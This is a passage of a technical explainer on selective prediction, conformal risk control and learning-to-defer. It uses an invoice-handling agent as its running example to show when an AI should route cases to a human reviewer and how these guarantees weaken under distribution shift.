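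Whether an empty list signals a novel case depends on the score. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret an empty list as novelty rejection and a list with both answers as ambiguity rejection. This makes sense for a score they used in one experiment, the distance from a case to the nearest other case with the same label. A case far from all the others fits neither label, so its list is empty. But with the invoice agent's score, a list is empty when the model gives all four actions less than 0.38, such as 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. This could easily happen with an ordinary invoice that is hard for the model, while the duplicate bill gets a list with a single high-scoring action.

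### Limiting the cost of misses

Set coverage counts every miss equally, but some misses do more harm than others. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced a method that replaces the miss rate with the average of any loss between 0 and 1, provided that the loss never rises as the prediction set grows.

Suppose leaving "dispute" off the list when it is the right action costs $2,000, and leaving off any other right action costs $100. Dividing by the largest cost gives losses of 1 and 0.05. If the company wants an average loss of at most $20 per invoice, its target is 0.01. It chooses the lowest cut-off $\lambda$ for which

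$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_{999}(\lambda) + 1}{1000} \le 0.01,$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration invoice $i$. The extra 1 stands for the new invoice, as if it caused the largest possible loss. The calibration losses can therefore add up to at most 9, which would allow eight missed disputes and 20 cheaper misses. If every miss has a loss of 1 and the target is 0.1, the formula allows 99 misses and the cut-off is the 900th smallest score again.

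The condition on the loss rules out selective risk, which can rise when the threshold gets stricter. For example, if the agent acts on 100 invoices and gets five wrong, a stricter threshold that removes 20 of the correct ones raises the error rate from 5% to 6.25%. *Conformal Risk Control* includes a proof that its procedure can miss the target by almost any amount when the loss can go up as well as down.

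Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaced that condition with a requirement of stability. The company picks the lowest confidence threshold at which the agent's error rate on the calibration data meets the target. The guarantee then depends on $K$, the largest number of places in the confidence ranking that the threshold moves when one case is removed. For targets below 50%, the bound on wrong actions, as a share of all invoices, is

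$$\alpha \times \text{answer rate} + \frac{2(1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

With a 5% target, a 60% answer rate, 999 calibration cases and an average $K$ of 5, this comes to 3.95% of all invoices, or about 6.6% of those the agent acts on. A score that ranks invoices well tends to keep $K$ small. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a more general bound, in which the possible excess over the target shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

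These limits apply to the average over many calibration sets. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure gives the company a bound that holds with 95% confidence for its own calibration set, which is usually more useful for selective risk.

### KnowNo: a robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, made an early attempt to use prediction sets to decide when a machine should ask a person. Their system, KnowNo, plans a robot's actions with a language model. Someone might tell the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

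The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds a fifth, E, for "an option not listed here". The probability the model then gives each letter serves as its confidence in that step. A conformal cut-off computed from a calibration set, typically of 400 scenarios, determines which steps stay on the list. The robot carries out the step if only one remains. Otherwise it shows the list to a person, who picks the right step, or stops the robot if the right step is missing. If the right answer is E, the person tells the robot what to do.

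For plans with several steps, the researchers calibrated on whole sequences, scoring each by the model's lowest confidence in any of its correct steps, so that the guarantee covered the entire plan. They also raised the cut-off slightly, which keeps more steps on the list, so that the promised success rate would hold with 99% confidence for their calibration set.

Here set coverage does translate into a success rate, because the person corrects every case with several options. In the invoice example, the agent might get 1,000 of its 6,000 actions wrong. If the reviewer handles the other 4,000 invoices perfectly, 9,000 of the 10,000 get the right action, a success rate of 90%. If the reviewer gets 5% of the 4,000 wrong, the success rate drops to 88%.

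In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. The researchers compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options to the prediction set until the model's probabilities for them add up to a chosen total. They adjusted that total so both methods had about the same planning success. A second experiment used a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

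| Experiment and method | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | none | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, never asking | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | none | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

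KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions than Simple Set, but it still asked a lot. In the sorting experiment it needed help at least once in 92% of trials. The kitchen results also show a gap of 11 percentage points between correct plans and completed tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can see the relevant objects and carry out whatever step it chooses, and sometimes it couldn't. When the researchers replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, the planning success rate stayed at 87% but the help rate rose to 86%. (They tested this without the physical robot.)

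The other large assumption is that the person always answers correctly. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) presents evidence for the weaker claim that people use prediction sets effectively. The person also never sees a case in which the robot's list contains only one option and that option is wrong. Option E helps when the model rates all four of its suggestions as poor, but it doesn't solve this problem. If the invoice agent had a fifth action called "none of these", the duplicate bill would still produce the list {pay}.

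*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended the approach to teams of robots. Each robot has its own list, so it is clear which one needs help. The guarantee also assumes that the robots carry out their actions without error.

### Language models that agree on a wrong answer

More recently, *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, ICML 2026) applied the rule to several language models working together. Such systems often have the models debate a question and accept the answer once they agree. The study tested whether prediction sets could catch the cases in which the models agree on a wrong answer.

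They used three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. Each model gave a probability for every option on a multiple-choice question, then read a summary of the others' reasoning and answered again, for four rounds in all. The researchers averaged the three models' probabilities for each option and used 1 minus the average as the nonconformity score. They tested mainly on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro, a collection of questions with up to ten options. They used a random half of each subject's questions for calibration and the other half for testing, which gave 4,158 test questions in total.

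Agreement was a poor sign of correctness. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 test questions, and they ended up unanimously wrong on 469 of those (24%). Including the questions on which they agreed from the start, they were unanimously wrong on 586, or 14% of all test questions.

With a coverage target of 95%, the final prediction set had more than one entry for 81.9% of the 586 wrong agreements, so a person would have reviewed about 480 of them. But it also had more than one entry for 31.9% of the 3,434 correct agreements, which would have led to about 1,095 unnecessary reviews, or more than two for every error caught.

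The average conceals large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Lowest average probability kept on the list | Wrong agreements sent to a person | Correct agreements sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 2.7% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Engineering | 0.5% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Law | 0.3% | 97.5% | 95.9% |

In mathematics, the models were already right about 94% of the time, so single-entry lists almost met the 95% target. The method therefore sent few questions to a person, and it let through 31 of the 35 wrong agreements. In law, where the models were often confidently wrong, the method could reach 95% only by keeping options with an average probability as low as 0.3%. The lists contained about seven of the ten options on average, and nearly every question went to a person. Coverage was close to the target in both subjects (94.5% and 96.4%), but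 it was a poor measure of how well the lists separated right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also tried stopping each debate as soon as the list had a single entry. Among questions settled this way before the last round, accuracy ranged from 90.0% to 96.8% across the eight subjects, compared with 67.9% to 94.9% when the debate stopped at agreement. In law, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 90.0%, but by the last round only 6.2% of the questions had a single-entry list. Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to leaving out harder questions, not to better reasoning. The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to this stopping rule either, because it holds for a round chosen in advance, and here the stopping round depends on the lists.

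A much simpler rule, sending a question to a person whenever the highest average probability was below 95%, did about as well. It caught 79.4% of the wrong agreements and flagged 26.8% of the correct ones. The prediction sets caught slightly more errors but led to more unnecessary reviews. Unlike the simpler rule, they come with a coverage guarantee and give the reviewer a list of plausible answers, though the list is not much help when it includes seven of the ten options.

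The calibration and test questions were exchangeable because they came from random halves of the same collection. A company that calibrates on last year's invoices and acts on this year's can't assume that the two sets are exchangeable.

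## Learning which cases to hand to a person

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every review, and KnowNo assumes that the person always picks the right option. But real reviewers handle some invoices better than others. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, trains systems to take this into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the problem in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the optimal rule and a training method for it that has since become standard.

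### Comparing the agent with the reviewer

The setting has a classifier $h$, which chooses an action for each invoice, and an expert, the reviewer, whose decision is $M$. The reviewer may have information that the classifier lacks. A rejector $r$ maps each invoice to 1 if the reviewer should decide and 0 if the agent should. If a wrong action counts as a loss of 1 and asking adds a cost $c$, the expected loss of the whole system is

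$$L(h,r) = E\big[(1-r(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{h(X)\neq Y\} + r(X)\,(\mathbf{1}\{M\neq Y\} + c)\big].$$

With $25 for a review and $500 for a mistake, $c$ is 0.05. Only one of the two terms applies to any given invoice, so the best rule picks the smaller expected loss for each invoice separately. It defers when

$$P(M=Y \mid X=x) - c \;\ge\; \max_y P(Y=y \mid X=x).$$

The left side is the reviewer's chance of being right minus the cost of asking. The right side is the probability that the agent's best action is right. If the reviewer never made a mistake, the left side would be 0.95 for every invoice, which is Chow's threshold. The two rules differ when the reviewer's accuracy varies. On the barely legible scans, the left side is 0.55, below the agent's 0.70, so the agent keeps those cases.

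A cleaning firm's monthly bill is a routine case. The agent gives "pay" a probability of 0.97, and the reviewer has judged 99% of such bills correctly. Acting has an expected cost of $15. Deferring has an expected cost of $30, made up of $25 for the review and $5 for the reviewer's mistakes, so the agent pays the bill.

The duplicate bill after the supplier takeover has the recorded fields of a payable invoice, so the system computes the same two numbers, 0.97 and 0.99, and the agent pays that too. The first number is extrapolated from past invoices that were right to pay, and the second from the reviewer's record on those invoices. Suppose the reviewer would catch the duplicate only 30% of the time. Acting then costs $500, while deferring costs an average of $375 ($25 plus 70% of $500). The company should therefore defer, even though the reviewer would usually miss the duplicate, but the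 past data contain neither of the probabilities it would need to work this out.

The reviewer might do much better after reading an email about the takeover. Mozannar and Sontag allow for such side information, but they say it is hard to identify the cases where it matters, since the rejector can't see it either.

Sometimes the agent does give a novel invoice a low score. When the first bill for computing power charged by the second arrives, the agent's highest score might be 0.40, and the system might assume the reviewer is right the usual 98% of the time. The system defers because this appears to cut the expected cost from $300 to $35. But the reviewer has never seen such a bill either. If the reviewer is right only half the time, the expected cost of deferring is actually $275, so deferring is still the right decision but saves only $25.

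### Training the rule

To train such a system, the company needs records of both the reviewer's decisions and the correct actions. The goal is to minimise the number of mistakes that the agent and reviewer make between them. But that number changes in jumps as the model's parameters change, and the usual training methods work by reducing a smooth quantity in small steps. The company therefore trains the system to minimise a substitute called a surrogate loss.

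Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class. The invoice agent's network would have five outputs, for the four actions and "defer", and would convert them into shares $s$ that add up to 1. The loss on one invoice is

$$-\log s_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\log s_{\text{defer}},$$

where $y$ is the correct action and $m$ is what the reviewer decided. The first term rewards a large share for the correct action. The second rewards a large share for "defer", but only on invoices that the reviewer got right.

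If the reviewer is right about an invoice with probability $q$, the average loss is lowest when each action's share is its probability divided by $1+q$ and the share for "defer" is $q/(1+q)$. For the bill for 100 boxes, part payment had a probability of 0.49 and dispute 0.44. If the reviewer, who can phone the supplier, is right 95% of the time, the ideal shares are about 0.25 for part payment, 0.23 for dispute and 0.49 for "defer". Every share has the same denominator, so picking the largest one gives the same decision as the optimal rule. (This version has no cost of asking, which Mozannar and Sontag handle with a more general loss.)

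A surrogate loss is consistent if any function that minimises it, among all possible functions, makes the same decisions as the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag's extension of the 2018 loss to more than two classes was not consistent, and in a test on the CIFAR-10 photographs it produced a model that never deferred. The classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so training never favoured deferring.

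But consistency guarantees nothing about a novel case. The loss is an average over the training distribution, so a kind of invoice that never occurs there does not affect it. A model can therefore reach the exact minimum and still make any decision on such an invoice.

The property also concerns all possible functions, whereas a real model belongs to a limited family. A further condition, realizable consistency, requires that if some classifier and rejector in the family would make no mistakes together with the expert, training finds a pair that does almost as well. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* that the early consistent losses and their extensions to several experts do not satisfy this condition.

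Instead of training jointly, a company can work in two stages. It trains the agent as usual, then trains a second model to predict whether the reviewer will be right, and compares that model's confidence with the agent's. This suits a company that has bought its agent and can't retrain it, but the agent doesn't learn to specialise. If a reviewer is perfect on foreign invoices, a small model should be fitted mainly to domestic ones, but separate training fits it to both.

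Mozannar and Sontag tested this with linear models on 200 artificial data sets, each with two groups of cases and an expert who was good at one of them. Joint training beat the two-stage method by an average of 6.4 percentage points when the loss was modified to stop the classifier from learning the cases the expert got right. With the standard loss, which is consistent, joint training did no better than the two-stage method.

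Another test used CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by 50 people. The simulated expert answered as a randomly chosen annotator would and was right 95.2% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy of the pair | Images sent to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 96.3% | 48% |
| Two-stage | 95.1% | 21% |

Joint training was more accurate than the two-stage method, which did no better than the expert alone. But joint training also deferred to the expert more than twice as often, and the experiment included no penalty for deferring. At the invoice company's prices, errors and reviews together would cost about $30.60 per case with joint training and $29.70 with the two-stage method. A fair comparison would have to include the price of a review in training.

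Deferral can also distribute errors less evenly between groups. In a test on abusive tweets, the classifier's rate of false accusations was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for others. A simulated moderator who was right 90% of the time on both groups had a gap of 3 points. When the two-stage method combined the classifier and the moderator, the gap was 45 points.

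### Reviewers who tire, learn or leave

The optimal rule depends on the reviewer's accuracy at the time of the decision. Suppose the agent's confidence on an invoice is 0.93, so acting has an expected cost of $35. If the reviewer is 99% accurate in the morning, asking has an expected cost of $30, and the agent should hand over the case. If the same reviewer is 90% accurate by late afternoon, asking costs $75 and the agent should act.

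Swings of this size do occur. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy patients fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's method uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, as the rejector. The network receives each new case along with whether the expert was right the last time the system asked. It adjusts how readily the system defers over the day, while the classifier stays fixed.

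They tested it on sequences of 50 CIFAR-10 images, using simulated experts whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply after the 30th image, the system was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a standard system that ignored time. The gains for the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains (3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points), though with only 200 answers per person, the smallest could be chance. They also found an improvement when they simulated a radiologist's working week, but they had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

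Most of the gain came from knowing how the expert's accuracy usually varies over the day. Without any feedback about the expert's answers, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but it still added only 0.58 points when one annotator's accuracy temporarily dropped by a further 15 points. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers gets too little feedback to detect that the expert has recovered. And whenever the rule classifies the reviewer as tired, the agent keeps more invoices, including any novel ones that the reviewer might have caught.

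Deferring cases can itself tire the expert. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models the expert's accuracy as a function of how many cases they have already received. In one simulated curve, accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% as the expert warms up, then falls towards 50%. Deferring a moderately hard case in the morning may therefore make the expert more likely to get a very hard one wrong in the afternoon. The system uses reinforcement learning to plan deferrals over the whole session, within upper and lower limits on the expert's workload. It beat standard deferral methods at the same answer rates on several image collections. All the experts were simulated, and their errors depended only on workload, not on the difficulty of the case. The simulation also leaves out the separate loss of attention caused by too many false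 alarms.

The available reviewers also change over time, and a company usually learns only how the option it chose turned out. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns under both conditions. For each case, the system sees which experts are available, either answers or picks one of them, and finds out only whether that choice was right. Its regret is the extra loss it accumulates compared with the best fixed rule of a certain linear kind, chosen with hindsight. Over $T$ cases the expected regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so the bound on average regret per case shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$, and cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many cases. If one option stands out almost completely in every case, the bound on total regret improves to $\sqrt{T}$.

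The proof assumes that the relation between inputs and correct answers is fixed and that linear rules can fit the problem. It also requires the system to choose at random with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at case number $t$ (or one half, if that is smaller), because otherwise the system would never learn about options it had stopped using. Few finance directors would agree to this, because with four actions and one reviewer, about 700 of the first 10,000 invoices would get a random choice, and four out of five of those choices would be an action without review.

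Dang and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 news stories in four categories, using a different step size from the one in the proof. Each of three simulated experts knew two categories perfectly and guessed on the others. The categories they knew and their availability changed during the run. The algorithm's accuracy rose over the run, and the experts it consulted were mostly right. Still, it had thousands of stories per category to learn from. A type of case that appears once a month would give it only one outcome a month, and only for the option it chose.

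### How people do on the cases they receive

Most of these results rely on simulated experts or on answers that people gave before any AI was involved. Experiments in which people receive the deferred cases show that both kinds of data can be misleading.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people, recruited online, to say whether an animal was present in photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Each person judged 80 photographs, all of which a model had deferred. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model's guess was wrong on half of them.

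Participants who saw no message about the model were right on 58.4% of the deferred images, where guessing would give 50%. Telling them that the model had deferred raised this to 61.9%, and the researchers suggest that people concentrated harder once they knew an image was difficult. The volunteers who originally labelled the collection were individually right about 96% of the time, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the volunteers were different people and saw mostly easier images. Even so, an accuracy estimate based on the whole collection would have been far too high for the deferred images.

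Participants' accuracy was 66.3% on photographs where the model's guess was correct and 50.5% where it was wrong, so they did no better than a coin toss in the cases where their help was needed. Showing them the model's wrong guess, without telling them that it had deferred, lowered their accuracy on those photographs to 41.9%.

A rule that estimates human accuracy case by case can do much better. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, trained one network to sort distorted pictures into 16 kinds of object and another to predict whether a person would sort each picture correctly. In an experiment with 196 participants, people classified 67.1% of randomly chosen pictures correctly. On the pictures that the system assigned to them, people who knew about the deferral got 84.5% right and people who didn't got 83.7%, a difference well within chance. The model would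 have got 60% of those pictures right. Overall, people and model together reached 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the model alone.

In the Serengeti study, the system deferred when the model's score fell within a set range, so it couldn't tell which of the uncertain photographs people would find easy. That may explain part of the contrast, though the tasks also differed. Hemmer and colleagues could predict human accuracy because they had human answers to pictures of the same kind, but a company has no such answers for a new kind of invoice.

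Telling people that a model has abstained can also change which mistakes they make. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each of three possible causes, and a model gave an assessment of each. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced the model's wrong assessments, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

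| On the causes affected | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong opinions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstaining was better than showing a wrong opinion. The remaining gap in accuracy, between 55% and 62%, was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians may have taken an abstention to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, compared with 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test that difference for significance, and the experienced group also included more physicians.

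If the rejector is trained on reviewer decisions from before the company had the agent, it learns how accurate reviewers were when they worked alone. Their accuracy may be different when an agent hands them the case.

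## How the guarantees fail when conditions are new

A reviewer's past accuracy can differ from their current accuracy, and the 999 calibration invoices can likewise differ from the invoices now arriving. How much of the 90% guarantee still holds then depends on how many of the arriving invoices are of a new kind and how different they are.

### Twenty invoices among ten thousand

Suppose the lists contain the right action for none of the month's 20 unplanned invoices and for 90% of the other 9,980. Overall set coverage is then 89.8%. Raising coverage of the ordinary invoices to 90.2% would be enough to bring the overall figure back to 90%.

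The company could not detect this failure from its totals. With 10,000 invoices a month, the number of misses varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 30. If the lists fail on all 20 novel invoices, that is 18 more misses than the two the company would expect from any 20 invoices. To detect the failure, someone would have to count the novel invoices separately, which requires knowing which ones they are.

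A much larger group can also have no coverage at all while the average stays at 90%, as long as it makes up no more than 10% of cases. Using ten times as many calibration invoices of the usual kinds would make the cut-off more precise but would not improve coverage for the 20.

### When no list can be right

For the duplicate bill after the supplier takeover, the right action was at least among the agent's four possible actions. Suppose another invoice comes from a supplier whose assets a court has just frozen, and the right action is to hold the payment and call the lawyers. The agent has no such action, so no list it produces can contain the right one, even if it lists all four. Raising the coverage target doesn't help, because it can only add more of those four actions to the list.

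If some past invoices had the same problem, the company can at least count them. If 50 of the 999 calibration invoices needed an action outside the four, no cut-off can guarantee a miss rate below 50/1,000, or 5%. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this lowest possible figure the minimum risk level. It matters a lot for language models because the candidate answers are often just a sample of the model's own responses. In one of the paper's experiments, Qwen2.5-14B generated ten responses to each of a set of medical exam questions, and about a third of the calibration questions had no correct answer among the ten. No method could have guaranteed a miss rate below 33% with those samples.

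Earlier researchers often removed questions from the calibration data if the sample did not contain the right answer. This let them state a lower miss rate, but the guarantee then covered only questions whose right answer was in the sample. The invoice company would make the same mistake if its calibration set left out every past invoice that fitted none of the four actions.

A wrong list is dangerous mainly when it has only one entry, because when it has several, the invoice goes to a reviewer who can call the lawyers. Adding a fifth action called "none of these", like KnowNo's option E, would help only if the model gave it a high enough score.

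### How much coverage a shift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how far coverage can fall when the new case and the calibration cases are not exchangeable. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the company buys a subsidiary whose invoices are unlike any it has seen, and these now make up 20% of the total while the rest are unchanged. The probability that an invoice comes from the subsidiary has risen from 0 to 0.2, so the distance is 0.2.

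Write $Z$ for the calibration cases followed by the new case, and $Z^i$ for the same sequence with the new case and calibration case $i$ swapped. Under exchangeability, a swap changes nothing about the joint probabilities. Otherwise each swap changes them by some distance, and the loss of coverage is at most the average of those distances:

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i).$$

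This version gives every calibration case equal weight. If the cases are independent and each calibration case is at a distance $d$ from the new one, each term in the sum is at most $2d-d^2$. A swap changes two positions in the sequence, and at each position one can pair draws from the two distributions so that they match with probability $1-d$. The draws match at both positions with probability $(1-d)^2$, so they differ somewhere with probability $1-(1-d)^2 = 2d-d^2$. For $d = 0.2$ this is 0.36, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 54%.

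*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses a simpler argument to get a tighter bound when all the calibration cases come from one distribution. For invoices of the old kind, the list contains the right action at least 90% of the time. The probability of any event differs by at most $d$ between the old and new distributions, so coverage on the new invoices is at least 90% minus $d$. Barber and colleagues' bound is looser here because it also applies when the calibration cases come from different distributions, such as invoices collected over a year of gradual change.

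| Distance between old and new cases | Guaranteed coverage, general bound | Guaranteed coverage, one calibration distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 89.6% | 89.8% |
| 0.05 | 80.3% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 15.1% | 40% |
| 1 | none | none |

These are worst cases, and the actual loss is often smaller. The general bound also holds if we measure the distance between the nonconformity scores instead of the invoices. If every supplier redesigned its letterhead, the old and new invoices might not overlap at all, but a model that ignores letterheads would produce the same scores as before, so coverage would not change. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a bound that is generally tighter still, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the shares of old and new scores that fall below any single threshold. In *C-GRPO* (2026),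 researchers calibrated a language model on school mathematics and tested it on much harder science questions, and coverage stayed well above the total variation bound.

The company can't rely on these refinements in advance because they depend on the score of the correct action, and nobody yet knows the correct action for a new kind of invoice. The distance also depends on the correct action. The duplicate bill has the same fields as a payable invoice, but the company hardly ever had reason to dispute past invoices with those fields. As a group, such bills are at a distance of nearly 1 from the calibration data, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for them. Barber and colleagues add that no other method could guarantee coverage for cases that are nothing like the old ones without further assumptions.

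The agent can also cause a shift itself. If suppliers notice that it pays short invoices without review, they will send shorter invoices. Mahrous and Di Pietro study systems that a company retrains until the model and the data it influences stop changing. Their sensitivity $L$ is the greatest distance the data can move for each unit of change in the model. If $L$ is 1 or more, no procedure can guarantee the coverage target in every such environment and still rule out any answers. If $L$ is below 1, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of roughly $1/(1-L)^2$, which is 4 at $L = 0.5$ and 100 at $L = 0.9$.

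### Eight supply-chain tasks during the pandemic

The bound limits how much coverage can be lost but doesn't predict the actual loss. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) measured coverage loss on business records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The eight tasks were to fill in fields such as an order's payment terms or shipping point. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the records from February to July 2020, used the other half to check coverage, and tested them on records from after July 2020. Each calibration set had at least 35,000 records, so small samples can't explain the results.

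The models were LightGBM classifiers, which combine many decision trees. Lee trained 50 for each task with different random seeds and set a coverage target of 90%. The table gives the averages.

| Task | Possible answers | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms (order) | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Delivery terms (item) | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
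| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |

In the three worst tasks, the prediction sets shrank while missing the correct answer more often. The models' entropy, which measures how widely they spread their probability over the possible answers, fell in all three and rose in the other four tasks for which Lee reports it. A company that treated small sets as a sign of safety would therefore have trusted these models more as their coverage fell sharply.

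Lee describes the models in the worst tasks as confidently wrong. That may not fully explain the lost coverage, because on the shipping-condition task the models' accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points while coverage fell by 71.6. Some of the loss may have come from empty lists, which the nonconformity score can produce. An answer's score was its own probability plus the probabilities of all the answers ranked above it. If the cut-off is 0.9 and the model gives its first choice a probability of 0.98, even that choice is over the cut-off and the list is empty. An abstention rule would send an empty list to a reviewer but would act on a wrong list with one entry.

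Three standard tests for a change in the data detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results had almost no relation to the severity of the damage (a rank correlation of at most 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement). They produced the same warning for the sales-office models, which lost nothing, as for the payment-terms models. For one test, Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a detection, although practitioners usually use a threshold of 0.1.

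Lee also tried a method that adjusts the sets as outcomes arrive. It raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points in the three worst tasks, but the sets for the sales-group task contained 74–89% of the 459 possible answers. Only the shipping-condition sets stayed small enough to be useful, with about 30% of the 45 possible answers.

A model's reliance on its single most important input was a better predictor of how much coverage it lost. The rank correlation between the two was 0.83 across the eight tasks, and 0.85 when Lee added eight other datasets. The shipping-condition and sales-group models relied most on the document number, and almost none of the document numbers in the test records had appeared in training. The sales-office models relied most on the sales organisation, and most of its values stayed the same. The invoice agent would have a similar weakness if it had learned to recognise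 payable bills by their order numbers.

But document numbers are presumably new in every period, and coverage fell by no more than 2 points on any task in a comparison that used only records from 2018 and 2019. New document numbers alone therefore can't explain the collapse.

The study is also limited because its pandemic records cover only eight tasks from one source, and results on them varied widely between random seeds. For the sales group, average coverage was 12.4% but the median was 0.5%, so most models failed almost completely and a few did much better. For the shipping point, the average was 72.7% and the median 89.9%, so most models were fine and a few failed badly.

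The choice of algorithm mattered just as much. On the shipping-condition task, LightGBM lost 71.6 points of coverage, while CatBoost, a similar method, lost 1.1. On the shipping-point task, LightGBM lost 18.5 points and CatBoost lost 61.8. Reliance on a single input was also a poor predictor of coverage loss for random forests and neural networks. A company therefore can't classify a shift as dangerous or harmless without considering the model.

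### When a stricter threshold stops helping

Rejection rules based on confidence have no coverage guarantee to lose, but they depend on the score ranking cases correctly. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a selective classifier with an ideal one that accepts every correct prediction before any wrong one. If the model's accuracy without abstention is $a$, the ideal classifier's accuracy at answer rate $c$ is 100% as long as $c$ is no more than $a$, and $a/c$ above that. The selective-classification gap is the shortfall from this ideal:

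$$\Delta(c) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - \text{accuracy on the cases answered}.$$

In the earlier comparison of rejection rules on three groups of invoices, the agent would get 315 of the 10,000 invoices wrong without abstention, an accuracy of 96.85%. If it acted on only 9,000, an ideal ranking would leave out all 315 errors. The agent's ranking leaves in 115, so its accuracy on those 9,000 is about 1.3 percentage points below the ideal.

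Rabanser and Papernot tested the effect of a shift on two image collections. The first was the CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial corruption at several levels of severity. The second was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer, in which the test images came from a different hospital system than the training images. The gap widened in both tests, and widened further as the corruption became more severe. Wrong predictions increasingly appeared among the most confident ones, so abstaining on the least confident cases no longer removed most of the errors.

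In these conditions, a stricter threshold can raise the error rate. In the earlier example, a merger brings in 300 duplicate bills and the agent pays them all. Suppose its confidence in each is 0.97, and it also acts on 6,000 ordinary invoices and gets 60 wrong. Its selective risk is then 5.7%. If the company raises the threshold to 0.96, the agent acts on only 3,000 ordinary invoices, with 15 errors, but it still pays all 300 duplicates. Its selective risk rises to 9.5%, and the reviewers have 3,000 more invoices to check.

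Rescaling the scores would not help much either. The company could adjust them so that a score of 0.96 again means 96% accuracy, but if the adjustment keeps the scores in the same order, the agent acts on the same invoices at any given answer rate. Rabanser and Papernot found that, on unshifted images, a common rescaling method made the scores much better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap because it changed the order.

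### New hospitals and new exam subjects

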